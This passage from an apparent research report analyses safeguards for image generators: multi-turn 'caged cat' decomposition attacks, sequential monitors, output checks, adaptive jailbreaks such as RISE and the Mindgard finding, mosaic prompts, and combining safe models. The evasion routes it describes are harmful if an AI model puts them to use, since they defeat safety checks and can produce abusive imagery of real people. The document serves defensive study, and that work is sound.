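However, a predictable decision does not show that the reasoning is useless. Many requests are easy, and a model could decide these immediately but still need to reason about harder ones. Divided requests seem especially likely to need reasoning, since the harm appears only when the model combines the pieces. Ri and colleagues studied text models, though, and did not address pictures built up through edits. A direct test would be to change "inside the cage" to "beside the cage" in the model's forecast and see whether the decision changes.

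### Rewarding every turn of a conversation

Training can also target the whole conversation. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed TAD-Align, a method for training models that read pictures and text over several turns. These models answer in text, so TAD-Align does not train an image generator, but it addresses harmful purposes that emerge gradually.

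The researchers first trained each model on about 500 examples, roughly 60% of which were refusals with reasons. They then used 7,000 conversations that other AI models had created by steering towards a harmful goal one turn at a time. The model in training produced eight responses for each example, and a larger model used the full conversation to score every turn for helpfulness and safety.

TAD-Align gives more weight to turns on which the model behaves inconsistently. For turn t it calculates

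Uₜ = (variance of the eight safety scores) × exp(−their average)

and converts these values into weights αₜ that add up to 1. The reward for the conversation is

r = Σₜ αₜ (0.1 × helpfulnessₜ + safetyₜ)

Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 1 and a conversation has two turns. On the first turn, all eight responses score 1, so the variance is 0 and U is 0. On the second, four score 1 and four score 0, so the variance is 0.25 and U is about 0.15. The second turn gets 54% of the weight and the first gets 46%.

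The formula gives the same result when all eight responses on a turn are unsafe as when all eight are safe: the variance is 0, so U is 0. The researchers expected the exponential term to deal with this case, but multiplying it by zero cancels it. This kind of reward training also compares the eight responses with each other, so the model learns little when all eight are equally bad. A divided request can easily produce such a turn, because the latest message looks harmless and the model complies every time.

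Even so, the method cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of unsafe answers from 48.9% to 28.1% on eight-turn conversations from a test called SafeMT. SPA-VL, an older method designed for single questions, cut it to 30.9% but made the answers much less helpful. Over-refusal did not rise in the second model the researchers trained, LLaVA-NeXT-7B. On one set of harmless requests, it fell from 17.0% to 12.8%, while SPA-VL raised it to 27.0%.

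On JailbreakV, a test of single questions, TAD-Align reduced Qwen's unsafe answers from 44.3% to 11.9%. The two tests use different material, but the method left more than twice as many failures in conversations as in single questions, even though it was built for conversations. Zhu and colleagues caution that they have not established how well the method resists deliberate attacks.

Both stages of the training mattered. With reward training alone, the models often identified a harmful purpose and answered anyway. A first stage that taught them to refuse largely corrected this. An image generator would probably need both stages too, since unified models have also produced pictures that they identified as harmful.

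### Reasoning in models that make and edit pictures

This can work in an image generator only if written reasoning influences what the model draws. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), a benchmark of image quality, suggests that it does in some models. On 200 tasks, reasoning in writing before drawing raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview by 7.4 points out of 100 and that of the open model Bagel by 6.1, but made no significant difference to a system based on Qwen-Image-Edit. Asking the models to review their own pictures over two rounds raised Gemini's score by 9.4 points but lowered Bagel's by 3.2.

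*UniGRPO* (2026) trains Bagel's reasoning and drawing together, using rewards based on the finished pictures. It aims to improve the quality of the pictures, not their safety. But the method accepts scores from any grader, including a model that can interpret images, so a company could use one that applies its own content rules. The grader would also have to score helpfulness, or the model could get full marks by drawing the same harmless picture for every request.

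Rewarding the final picture does not ensure that the forecast is accurate, but two methods from outside image generation show how a developer might train the forecast itself. *SafeCap* (2026) trains models to describe an uploaded picture before they answer a question about it. It rewards a description when a separate language model, which receives only the description, reaches the same conclusion about safety as the model in training. This encourages descriptions that include the details relevant to safety. However, the separate model cannot check those details against the picture. If the description put the cat beside the cage when it was inside, both models might classify the picture as safe.

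*JANUS* (2026) trains a guard for software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. The guard summarises what is likely to happen next and then judges whether the agent should continue. Training rewards summaries that improve this judgement. An image editor would need something similar, although computer commands have quite different consequences from picture edits.

The two closest proposals for image editing come from papers mainly about attacks. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) has the language component of an open editing model predict, before drawing starts, whether the edited image would be acceptable. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) uses all the words and pictures supplied to reconstruct the intended edit, including what should change and how, and judges the outcome.

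Both rely on translating a visual request into language, where models have had more safety training. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* found that editing services responded much more strongly to a harmful instruction than to a harmful picture. Translation could help with this weakness, but not if it missed the relation that makes the picture harmful.

A system can also change a request after finding a problem in it. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that rewrites risky prompts before drawing and then checks the finished picture. It argues that the same scene can be acceptable or offensive depending on the setting, such as a dance at a party or at a funeral. *TIDIER* (2026) looks for stereotypes that come from pairing a group of people with an object or action, where no single word is offensive. It repairs the prompt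 before drawing and checks again as the picture forms, using the original prompt for comparison.

Forecasting is easier once the picture has begun to form, because the system can examine a rough version. *GuardPaint* (2026) checks for unsafe structure as a diffusion model removes noise and steers the picture towards a safe alternative, much as a safe completion does in text. For the birdcage rule, *GuardPaint* would have to intervene after the cat and the cage had taken shape but before the bars were fixed in front of the fur.

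*SafeEditor* (2025) works even later, on finished pictures, but its training data may also be useful for forecasting. In each of its 27,253 cases, a model reasons about a picture, judges its safety and, if necessary, writes a better prompt for a new version. This process can run for up to four rounds. A developer could rearrange these cases so that the reasoning and judgement come before the first picture.

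### What thinking changed in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI ran the largest published test of an image generator with this kind of training when it evaluated ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The product has two modes. Instant mode, which all ChatGPT users received, draws without long reasoning. Thinking mode, the one OpenAI trained in safe completions, plans the composition first, including the spatial relationships between its elements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*.

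OpenAI ran the same 3,112 hostile prompts in both modes. Thinking mode produced so few prohibited pictures on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough to measure recall reliably. The table compares the two modes.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
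| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Missed by both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The percentages in the last four rows are shares of the prohibited pictures. To find how often a hostile prompt led to a prohibited picture that would have reached the user, multiply the share of pictures that were prohibited by the share of those that both checks missed:

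- instant mode: 685/3,112 × 27/685 = 27/3,112 = 0.87%
- thinking mode: 464/6,944 × 58/464 = 58/6,944 = 0.84%

In thinking mode, the model drew prohibited pictures less than a third as often as in instant mode, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of them. For every 10,000 hostile prompts, the model would draw about 1,530 fewer prohibited pictures in thinking mode, but only about three fewer would reach users. If the checks had worked as well as they did in instant mode, about 0.26% of hostile prompts would have resulted in a prohibited picture reaching the user.

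Most likely, the trained model and the checks recognise many of the same requests. Both can easily recognise a prompt that openly asks for a caged cat. Once the model steers such prompts to safe pictures, most of the remaining prohibited pictures come from prompts that are harder to recognise. The fall in the prompt check's recall, from 77.2% to 47.8%, fits this explanation. A company therefore can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying each safeguard's separately measured failure rate, because that assumes the safeguards fail independently.

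Another possible explanation is that thinking mode, which can search the web and produce more elaborate images than instant mode, created new kinds of prohibited pictures that the checks were poor at catching. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by publishing which prompts got past the checks in each mode.

The final rates may be similar partly by luck, because they are based on only 27 and 58 pictures. Even if every attempt were independent, the data would fit a true rate for thinking mode anywhere from about 40% below that of instant mode to about 50% above it. Repeating the same prompts adds to the uncertainty, since a few difficult ones may account for many of the 58 pictures.

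Even if the final rates are equal, the lower rate of prohibited pictures matters wherever the model runs without those checks. OpenAI did not test a thinking mode without safe-completion training, so some of the improvement could come from the reasoning itself. It also published no over-refusal figure for thinking mode, so the model may have achieved some of the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% by also refusing pictures that the rules allow.

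A later comparison shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On the test set for Images 2.5, the larger version of the new model ended with a safe picture for 77.0% of hostile prompts, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found that this increase was statistically significant, but the decrease in unsafe pictures shown to users was not.

Most importantly for requests that arrive in pieces, OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 do not separate multi-step editing from other requests. The rate for pictures built up over several edits could be much higher than the 6.7% average, particularly if most training examples stated the whole request at once. Thinking mode could just as well do better on edits than on single prompts, since it can reason about where things are in the picture.

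OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that "follows editing instructions more reliably across multiple turns", but the card for Images 2.5 breaks down results only by policy area, not by number of edits. OpenAI could test whether the number of edits matters by requesting the same prohibited pictures directly and through a series of edits, in both modes, and counting how many the image model drew before any check intervened. Repeating the test with similar but permitted pictures, such as one where the cat ends up beside the cage, would show whether the model was considering the finished picture or just refusing more often in long conversations.

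## Checking the whole conversation and the final image

A model trained to refuse has to predict what a picture will show before drawing it. A separate check can examine the finished picture or read the whole conversation that led to it. Both kinds of check leave the image model able to draw cats and birdcages. How much a check can catch depends first on what the company gives it to examine.

### When the caged cat becomes visible

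Suppose a user builds the forbidden picture in four messages:

1. "Draw a brass birdcage on a table."
2. "Open its door."
3. "Add a tabby cat next to it."
4. "Put him in there and shut the door."

The table shows what three kinds of check would find: one that reads only the latest request, a sequential monitor that judges the accumulated conversation, and an output check.

| Message | Latest request | Accumulated conversation | Finished image |
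|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A birdcage | A birdcage | An empty cage |
| 2 | A door to open | A cage with an open door | An empty, open cage |
| 3 | A cat next to something | A cat next to an open cage | A cat next to an open cage |
| 4 | Someone to put somewhere | **A cat to shut in a cage** | **A caged cat** |

The check on the latest request never finds a violation. The sequential monitor can find it at the fourth message, before the image model has drawn anything, if it correctly links "him" to the tabby and "there" to the cage. The output check finds it slightly later but doesn't have to interpret either word.

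Small changes to the example can favor one check over the other. If the fourth message were "move him to the middle", it would be unclear from the conversation whether the cat ends up inside the cage or in front of it, and only the output check could resolve this. If the user had uploaded a photograph of the cage, a monitor that stored only text would have no record of it. By contrast, if the user requested a comic whose panels would each pass an output check, a monitor that had read every request might detect what the comic means as a whole.

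A check for a rule about a single picture may not need the whole conversation. The previous picture already contains the results of earlier edits, so that picture and the latest instruction are usually enough, even if the user asked for the cage 40 messages ago. But if the image model also receives earlier messages, those may include a standing instruction, so a check should receive at least whatever the image model receives. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT Images 2.5, where its safety reasoning model checks all the text and images that go to the image tool.

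### How a sequential monitor works

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, built a sequential monitor for image generators. They were concerned with illustrated stories in which each picture looks ordinary but the series expresses hatred of a group. Their monitor sits between the user and the image model and works as follows:

1. The user sends a prompt.
2. The monitor adds it to an ordered list of all the earlier prompts. If the user began by uploading a picture, the monitor keeps the picture itself, not a written summary of it.
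3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model that reads text and images, judges whether the list as a whole expresses hateful intent.
4. If it does, the monitor blocks the request and ends the session. Otherwise the image model draws the picture, and the process starts again with the next prompt.

The researchers used a separate model as the judge because an image generator may answer a question about safety with another picture.

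The researchers tested the monitor on 55 hateful stories of two to five pictures, adapted from posts on a public message board and written in both English and Chinese. For each story they also wrote a harmless version with a similar setting and plot, so the monitor could not score well just by flagging sensitive subjects. One pair differs mainly in a single character and that character's last line. The monitor stopped 107 of the 110 hateful sequences (97.3%) and 2 of the 110 harmless ones (1.8%). In a second test, in which the user supplied the first picture, it stopped 92.6% of 969 hateful sequences and none of 990 harmless ones.

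The safeguards already in place stopped far less. When Leng and colleagues ran the hateful stories without the monitor on five image generators from Google and OpenAI, only 2.2% to 6.2% of the sessions failed to produce every picture. Some of those failures may have been technical errors. The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, so the results don't cover any extra protection in the chat products.

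These are strong results for a monitor that only needs an existing model and an instruction, but the test conditions were favourable. The 969 sequences in the second test are versions of the same 55 stories, so they vary much less than 969 separate stories would. No session had more than five prompts, and every prompt was part of the story. An illustrator's editing session might include dozens of requests about colours and borders, and the tests don't show whether the judge would still connect a cage in the third message with a cat in the fiftieth. Some stories also depended on dialogue the user dictated, which is easier to judge than the position of a cat.

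If one session in a thousand were hateful, then at the rates from the first test, the monitor would stop about 19 harmless sessions for every hateful one. The real number would probably be lower, because the harmless twins resemble hateful stories much more closely than most people's requests do.

The monitor makes a new decision after every message, so a longer session has more chances for a false alarm. If each decision independently had a 0.6% chance of being a false alarm, a 40-message session would have about a 21% chance of being ended by mistake. The decisions are not independent, because the monitor reads mostly the same text each time, but a company can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured over five messages will hold over 40.

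One remedy is to set the monitor's threshold using complete sessions. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues studied a simple version for language models, in which the monitor raises an alarm when a running risk signal from a separate model crosses a threshold. They chose the threshold by risk control, a statistical procedure that uses known examples to keep a chosen kind of error below a limit. In tests on mathematical reasoning and hostile prompts, this monitor did about as well as more advanced ones that use sequential hypothesis testing, which weighs evidence as it accumulates.

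An image company could adapt the idea by running its monitor on 1,000 ordinary editing sessions and recording the highest risk score in each. If the company set the threshold so that only ten sessions exceeded it, about 1% of similar sessions would trigger a false alarm, regardless of length. This works for false alarms because next month's ordinary users will probably resemble this month's. It works less well for recall because people trying to get around a monitor may behave unlike anyone in the sample.

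Rereading the conversation also takes computing power. If every prompt were 50 tokens long, checking only the latest request would mean reading 1,000 tokens over 20 messages, while rereading the whole conversation each time would mean reading 10,500, plus any pictures. Checking the previous picture and the latest instruction takes the same amount of computing at every step, and it protects privacy better because the company can keep less of what the user has said. A company could use that check for rules about single pictures and reserve full rereading for harms that develop across several pictures.

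### Judging the picture together with the request

An output check can examine an image alongside the input that produced it. Anthropic's 2026 constitutional classifiers, which protect its language models, evaluate responses this way. The input matters because a check can't determine whether an answer such as "the second one, then the fourth" is harmful without the question.

A picture alone can also reveal too little to judge whether a request is harmful. A joint check of the picture and the conversation could connect a realistic picture of empty supermarket shelves with the user's earlier remark that it will accompany a false report. It could also avoid some over-refusal, for example when the conversation shows that an extremist poster is for a history lesson.

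The extra information creates a new weakness because the user writes much of it. If someone insists throughout the conversation that the cat in the cage is a soft toy, a joint check might be misled. The judges in UniSAFE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, had instructions that reduce this risk. For pictures edited over four turns, each judge received all four pictures and all four editing instructions, but had to base its decision on what the last picture showed, whatever the intent. It used the earlier pictures to determine what the edits had added. A company could use the same approach in a live check, but the check would lack the description of the attacker's intended picture that the UniSAFE judges had.

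Another option is to run the output check twice, with and without the conversation, and block the picture if either check rejects it. The user's explanations could then make the system stricter but never more lenient. However, the history teacher's explanation of the poster would no longer help. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of allowed pictures, the two together would wrongly block between 2% and 4%.

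A check can scan a written answer as the model produces it and stop the model mid-sentence. With an image, it usually can't detect whether a cat is behind bars or in front of them until the picture is nearly complete. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to check an image model's inputs together before it starts, as OpenAI does with uploads and prompts for edits.

### Harm spread over several pictures

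Sometimes only the pictures are available, such as when a social media company receives a comic made elsewhere. Leng and colleagues tested how well existing checks and their own methods recognised hateful stories from the pictures alone. In the table, "combined" means the check received all the pictures joined into one image, and "separate" means it received them as a set.

| Check | Pictures | Recall | Harmless stories flagged |
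|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Combined | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Combined | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Combined | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Combined | 66.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing first | Combined | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing first | Separate | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Separate | 25.9% | 0.4% |
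| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training | Separate | 78.9% | 5.9% |

The first three, which are dedicated safety tools, did worse than most of the general-purpose models. They were built mainly to recognise prohibited content in a single picture or message, but in these stories the prohibited content emerges only when the pictures are read together.

Asking Gemini to describe the story before judging it raised recall by 13.5 percentage points and cut the share of harmless stories it flagged from 3.1% to 0.3%. Describing the story therefore helped Gemini tell harmful stories from harmless ones, since caution alone would have increased false alarms. This is better evidence for describing first than the Think-Twice tests by Wang and colleagues, because those tests included no harmless requests.

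Further training on only 200 hateful and 200 harmless stories roughly tripled Qwen's recall. But some of the training and test pictures came from the same plots, so the model may do worse on new plots. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers had a similar problem with pairs of concepts missing from their training.

Even the best of these results is worse than the sequential monitor's in the test where the user supplied the first picture. The comparison is fairly clean because both checks used the same 1,959 stories and the same Gemini model. Gemini missed about 72 of the hateful stories when it had the first picture and the prompts, and about 192 when it had only the finished pictures. A company that runs an image generator has the prompts, so it would be ignoring useful evidence if it checked only the pictures.

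Animation makes the problem harder because viewers can see something that no single frame contains. In November 2026, OpenAI made it possible to create GIFs, which are short looping animations, with Images 2.6. A nineteenth-century toy called a thaumatrope illustrates the effect. It was a disc with a bird on one side and an empty cage on the other, and when it spun, viewers saw the bird inside the cage. A GIF that alternated quickly between a cat and an empty birdcage could make viewers see a caged cat in the same way.

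Companies already had checks for moving pictures. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025), the safeguards for its video generator examine the prompt, the frames of the finished video and a transcript of the sound. A check that judged each frame separately would pass the cat and the cage. Even if it received the frames in order, it might describe "a cat, then a cage" unless it also accounted for their speed. The tests by Leng and colleagues suggest that examining pictures together helps, but they used still pictures in which timing played no part.

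### What the checks contribute in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 shows how much a commercial service depends on its blocks, and how this varies with the kind of harm. OpenAI sent hostile prompts to the complete system and sorted the results into safe pictures, blocks and unsafe pictures that the user would have received. The table gives the results for Sunburst, the larger of the two versions, and the last column gives the rate of unsafe pictures for Images 2.0.

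| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
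| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |
| **All** | **77.0%** | **21.9%** | **1.09%** | **1.64%** |

Without the checks, up to 89.6% of the prompts for sexual content could have given the user an unsafe picture. The true figure may be lower, because some blocked prompts might have led to safe pictures. But the published results give no reason to think the model could be safe without blocks in this category.

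For hate, the corresponding maximum is 12.3%. Most of the hostile prompts produced a picture that OpenAI's automated grader labeled safe. The chat model may have rewritten the request, or the image model may have avoided the hateful part. The grader may also have missed some hateful pictures. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors, and results from Leng and colleagues suggest that hatred conveyed by ordinary-looking content is especially easy for a model to miss.

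Between the two generations of the product, Images 2.0 and Sunburst, protection against hateful prompts shifted from the checks to the rest of the system. The share of these prompts that ended in a safe picture rose from 82.7% to 87.7%, and the share that ended in a block fell from 16.9% to 11.9%. Both changes were statistically significant. The share that ended in an unsafe picture stayed at 0.36%.

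The checks were weakest on wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offences. Of the prompts that did not end in a safe picture, the checks blocked over 99% of those for sexual content but only about 78% of those for wrongdoing. Nudity can be recognised by sight, but a forged receipt may look exactly like a real one.

Flare, the smaller version of Images 2.5, showed an unsafe picture for 1.41% of the prompts. Neither Flare nor the larger version, Sunburst, differed significantly from Images 2.0, overall or in any category. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 3,100 prompts, with 34 unsafe pictures for Sunburst, 44 for Flare and 51 for Images 2.0. For extremism, the apparent fall from 2.56% to zero could be a difference of one picture in 39.

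OpenAI compared the systems prompt by prompt, using a statistical test that considers only the prompts on which their results differ. The difference of 17 pictures was not significant, but it would have been if Sunburst and Images 2.0 had mostly failed on the same prompts. Most of Sunburst's failures must therefore have come from prompts on which Images 2.0 did not fail. Chance could explain much of this mismatch. If so, running the same prompts again would produce a partly different set of failures.

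The rates are also hard to compare between tests. OpenAI's April results imply that Images 2.0 let through 0.87% of hostile prompts in its ordinary mode, about half the rate in the September card. Between the two, OpenAI changed its evaluation to focus on whether the finished picture would be harmful in practice, instead of whether it matched a list of prohibited categories. This change makes sense for requests that arrive in pieces, because their harm lies in the result, but it means that a higher rate in a later card doesn't necessarily indicate a less safe product.

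OpenAI's monitoring for biological misuse extends beyond a single conversation. OpenAI treats Images 2.5 as if the model could give significant help with biological weapons, although its tests did not find that it could. The safety reasoning model therefore applies a special biological policy to every input and output. OpenAI combines the results with other signals of continuing misuse, which human reviewers and other models then examine. This could reveal a harmful request spread over several sessions on one account. OpenAI says the monitor's recall and precision are comparable to those of its text monitors, but gives no figures for either.

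### How much outsiders can verify

Outside researchers can test a complete service, but they usually can't tell which part of it stopped a request. The tests in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* and those by Leng and colleagues show how often Google's services returned a picture, but not whether better training or a better check would have changed the results. OpenAI's cards do separate safe pictures from blocked requests, but they rely on the company's own prompts and grader.

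Developers can publish more detail. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier that identifies images of child sexual abuse, with a model card covering tests on prepared data, performance across demographic groups, performance in live use and trials by partner organisations. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this a rare move. They write that platforms had until then relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images, and that the classifiers' creators had been reluctant to publish evidence of how well the tools worked.

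A company choosing an output check for its image generator would need to know how many prohibited images the check misses and how many of its alarms are correct. Testers can measure the misses on prepared data, because they know the right answer for each image. They can measure the share of correct alarms in live use, where nearly everything people upload is permitted. For requests that arrive in pieces, the company would also need to know how the check performs on pictures whose parts are all harmless.

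## What counts as robust, and which limits training cannot remove

When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, about 99% of the hostile prompts ended safely. Whether that makes the service robust depends on the definition, and a company with a birdcage rule could mean any of five things by "robust".

| Meaning | Claim about the birdcage rule | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low failure rate on a fixed test | Few hostile prompts written in advance produce a caged cat | A large set of prompts and a reliable grader |
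| Low failure rate under adaptive attack | Few attempts succeed even when attackers study the safeguards and adjust | Skilled testers with time and feedback, and people to confirm their successes |
| High cost per success | Getting a caged cat takes many attempts, much money or rare skill | The attempts, hours and suspended accounts behind each success |
| Quick repair | The company soon closes any weakness it learns of, including close variants | Dates of reports and repairs, and new tests after each repair |
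| Guarantee | No request or series of requests can produce a caged cat | A proof, or a review of every possible output |

Published results support the first claim best. On fixed tests, 0.87% of hostile prompts got a prohibited picture past the safeguards of Images 2.0 in instant mode, and 1.09% did so with the larger version of Images 2.5. The first figure comes from 27 failures in 3,112 prompts, so the true rate for such prompts is probably between 0.6% and 1.3%. Results for small categories are much less certain. Images 2.5 failed on none of the extremism prompts, but the test probably had only about 39 of them, and a system that failed 7% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing them all. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts with no failures.

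OpenAI says its findings for Images 2.5 apply only to "a fixed adversarial test set" and the configurations it tested. UniSAFE, a fixed test, includes requests that arrive in pieces, and the 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google failed on at least 31% of those requests.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. It is a better guide to what a determined user could do, because the prompts change in response to whatever the safeguards stop. It is also harder to score. A program that learns from an automated grader will find the grader's mistakes as well as the image generator's, so people have to confirm the successes. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI and Google models adaptively, and they were not robust in this second sense. Up to 13% of prompts produced nudity that people confirmed, and estimated rates were higher for several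 other kinds of content.

The effort needed per success is harder to judge, because OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report only success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 111 at 0.9%. According to OpenAI, the fastest setting of Images 2.6 can make a picture in as little as six seconds. At that speed, 111 attempts would take about 11 minutes, so the main difficulty would have to be something other than time, such as the skill needed to write the prompts or the loss of accounts.

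The evidence on quick repair is mixed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), the BBC reported in June 2026 that researchers at the security company Mindgard had got ChatGPT to make violent and sexual pictures, and that their method still worked with small changes after OpenAI added safeguards. The security company Malwarebytes notes that OpenAI announced the repair after the BBC contacted it, although the researchers had sent their report in May. One company's repair also doesn't fix other services. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same weakness affected Grok, a competing chatbot.

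None of these results supports a guarantee, because they all come from samples of requests, and attackers have a strong incentive to send requests unlike those sampled.

### Why a low average is not enough

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.9% of attempts leak, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. The chance passes 50% at the 77th attempt. The table shows how far the leak rate would have to fall for a model to withstand repeated attempts.

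| Leak per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 9% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

For some harms, a single success is all the user needs. If one attempt in 100 produces a fake sexual picture of a classmate, the 99 failed attempts don't protect the classmate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose a user picks one hostile prompt at random from the test set and sends it 100 times. If every prompt has a 0.9% chance of success each time, the user has a 60% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture. If 0.9% of the prompts always work and the others never do, the average leak is the same, but the user's chance stays at 0.9% however often they repeat the prompt. If a tenth of the prompts each work 9% of the time, the chance is about 10%. So 60% is the worst case for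 the company when a user only repeats one prompt.

Few determined users would repeat one prompt. A user who sends 100 different prompts, each drawn at random from the same set, has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in all three cases. A user who notices which attempts nearly worked can do better, and one who finds a reliable method can share it with thousands of others. Once a method is shared, different users' attempts are no longer independent either, and the average from a fixed test can quickly become wrong.

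Limits on accounts change the calculation. Suppose a company suspends an account at its fifth block, and each hostile attempt independently has the same chances as in the test of Images 2.5: 1.09% for a prohibited picture, 21.9% for a block and 77.0% for a safe picture. Safe pictures don't count towards suspension, so only the other two outcomes matter. Of those, 1.09/(1.09 + 21.9), or 4.74%, are prohibited pictures. The chance of getting one before the fifth block is

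1 − (1 − 0.0474)⁵ ≈ 22%

Without suspensions, the same user would almost certainly succeed eventually. With them, using ten accounts instead of one raises the chance of success from 22% to 91%, so the value of the limit depends on how hard it is to open another account. Suspensions make each success harder to achieve without changing any model. They work less well against requests that arrive in pieces, because a user whose individual messages all look harmless may collect very few blocks. They can also affect honest users, since an illustrator who works on dark subjects could reach five mistaken blocks in a long afternoon.

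An average also hides differences between kinds of content. At Images 2.5's 2.86% rate for wrongdoing, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. At its 0.36% rate for hate, that probability falls to about 30%. The overall rate of 1.09% depends on how many prompts of each kind OpenAI put in the test, so it may differ from the rate for a specific kind of content, such as forged receipts.

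Finally, a low leak rate can still let through many pictures. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. If one in 100,000 of those came from a hostile request, there would be 40,000 attempts a week, and a leak rate of 0.9% would let through about 360 prohibited pictures a week.

### Permitted outputs that add up to a prohibited one

Better training could lower all these rates. Glukhov and colleagues, whose mosaic prompts divide a request among independent conversations, argue that something would remain even if every check were perfect. Their argument concerns language models, and it runs roughly as follows:

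1. A complex output consists of parts and a structure that joins them.
2. The parts of a prohibited output can each be permitted. A company can't forbid them all, because permitted outputs use the same parts.
3. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, where the check doesn't see the other parts.
4. The user knows the structure, or can find it out.
5. The user can therefore collect the parts and assemble the prohibited output, although every answer obeyed the rules.

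The second premise is hard to deny, at least in its extreme form. Any text consists of letters, just as any picture consists of coloured dots, and a language model that couldn't produce letters would be useless.

But the extreme form makes the fourth premise much less plausible. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, someone who gets the alphabet from a language model learns nothing, because they must already know a dangerous text to arrange the letters into it. Smaller parts are more certain to be permitted, but they leave the user more work. The argument matters in practice when the parts are large enough to be useful but still harmless on their own. A cat and a birdcage meet both conditions, since the user only has to put one inside the other.

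Glukhov and colleagues also describe a worst case in which a service allows only two different answers. If the model can follow conditional instructions, a user could treat one answer as 0 and the other as 1, and extract any prohibited text one bit at a time. An uncompressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has about 25 million bits. Extracting it at one request per second would take 291 days, and the model would have to give the right bit every time. The worst case therefore rules out a guarantee that training can prevent extraction, but it hardly affects the effort needed per success.

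A related result concerns checks that examine only the output. If a model can apply any reversible code the user specifies, any harmless-looking answer could be a prohibited one in code. The check has no information about which codes the user knows, so in theory it has to allow every output or none. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real models may not follow such instructions accurately. They add that the result would not apply to "global" checks, which examine inputs as well as outputs, although mosaic prompts could still defeat those.

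A company can do most about the third premise, by linking the conversations on each account. Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to avoid the argument's conclusion altogether, which is to restrict inputs and outputs to an approved list and review every combination. An image service that did this, for example by offering 500 approved pictures, would no longer be an image generator.

They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem as well as a machine learning one. Security engineers routinely work on systems they can't make perfectly safe, so they restrict who has access to what and monitor how people use it. Of the five meanings of robust, they give up on the guarantee and work on making attacks harder and repairing failures.

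### Safe systems in combination

In the mosaic argument, every part is permitted. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) drops that condition and considers a user with access to several models, who chooses at each step which model to ask and what to ask it. Many prohibited tasks have one part that is difficult but harmless and another that is easy but prohibited. The user can take the difficult part to a strong model, which will do it even if its refusal training is good, and the easy part to a weak model that seldom refuses.

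For example, the birdcage company's generator might draw a sunlit room with a detailed brass cage, which its rules allow. A small open model that could not have drawn the room might still be able to add a cat. The generator was right to accept the request it received, and no one tricked it.

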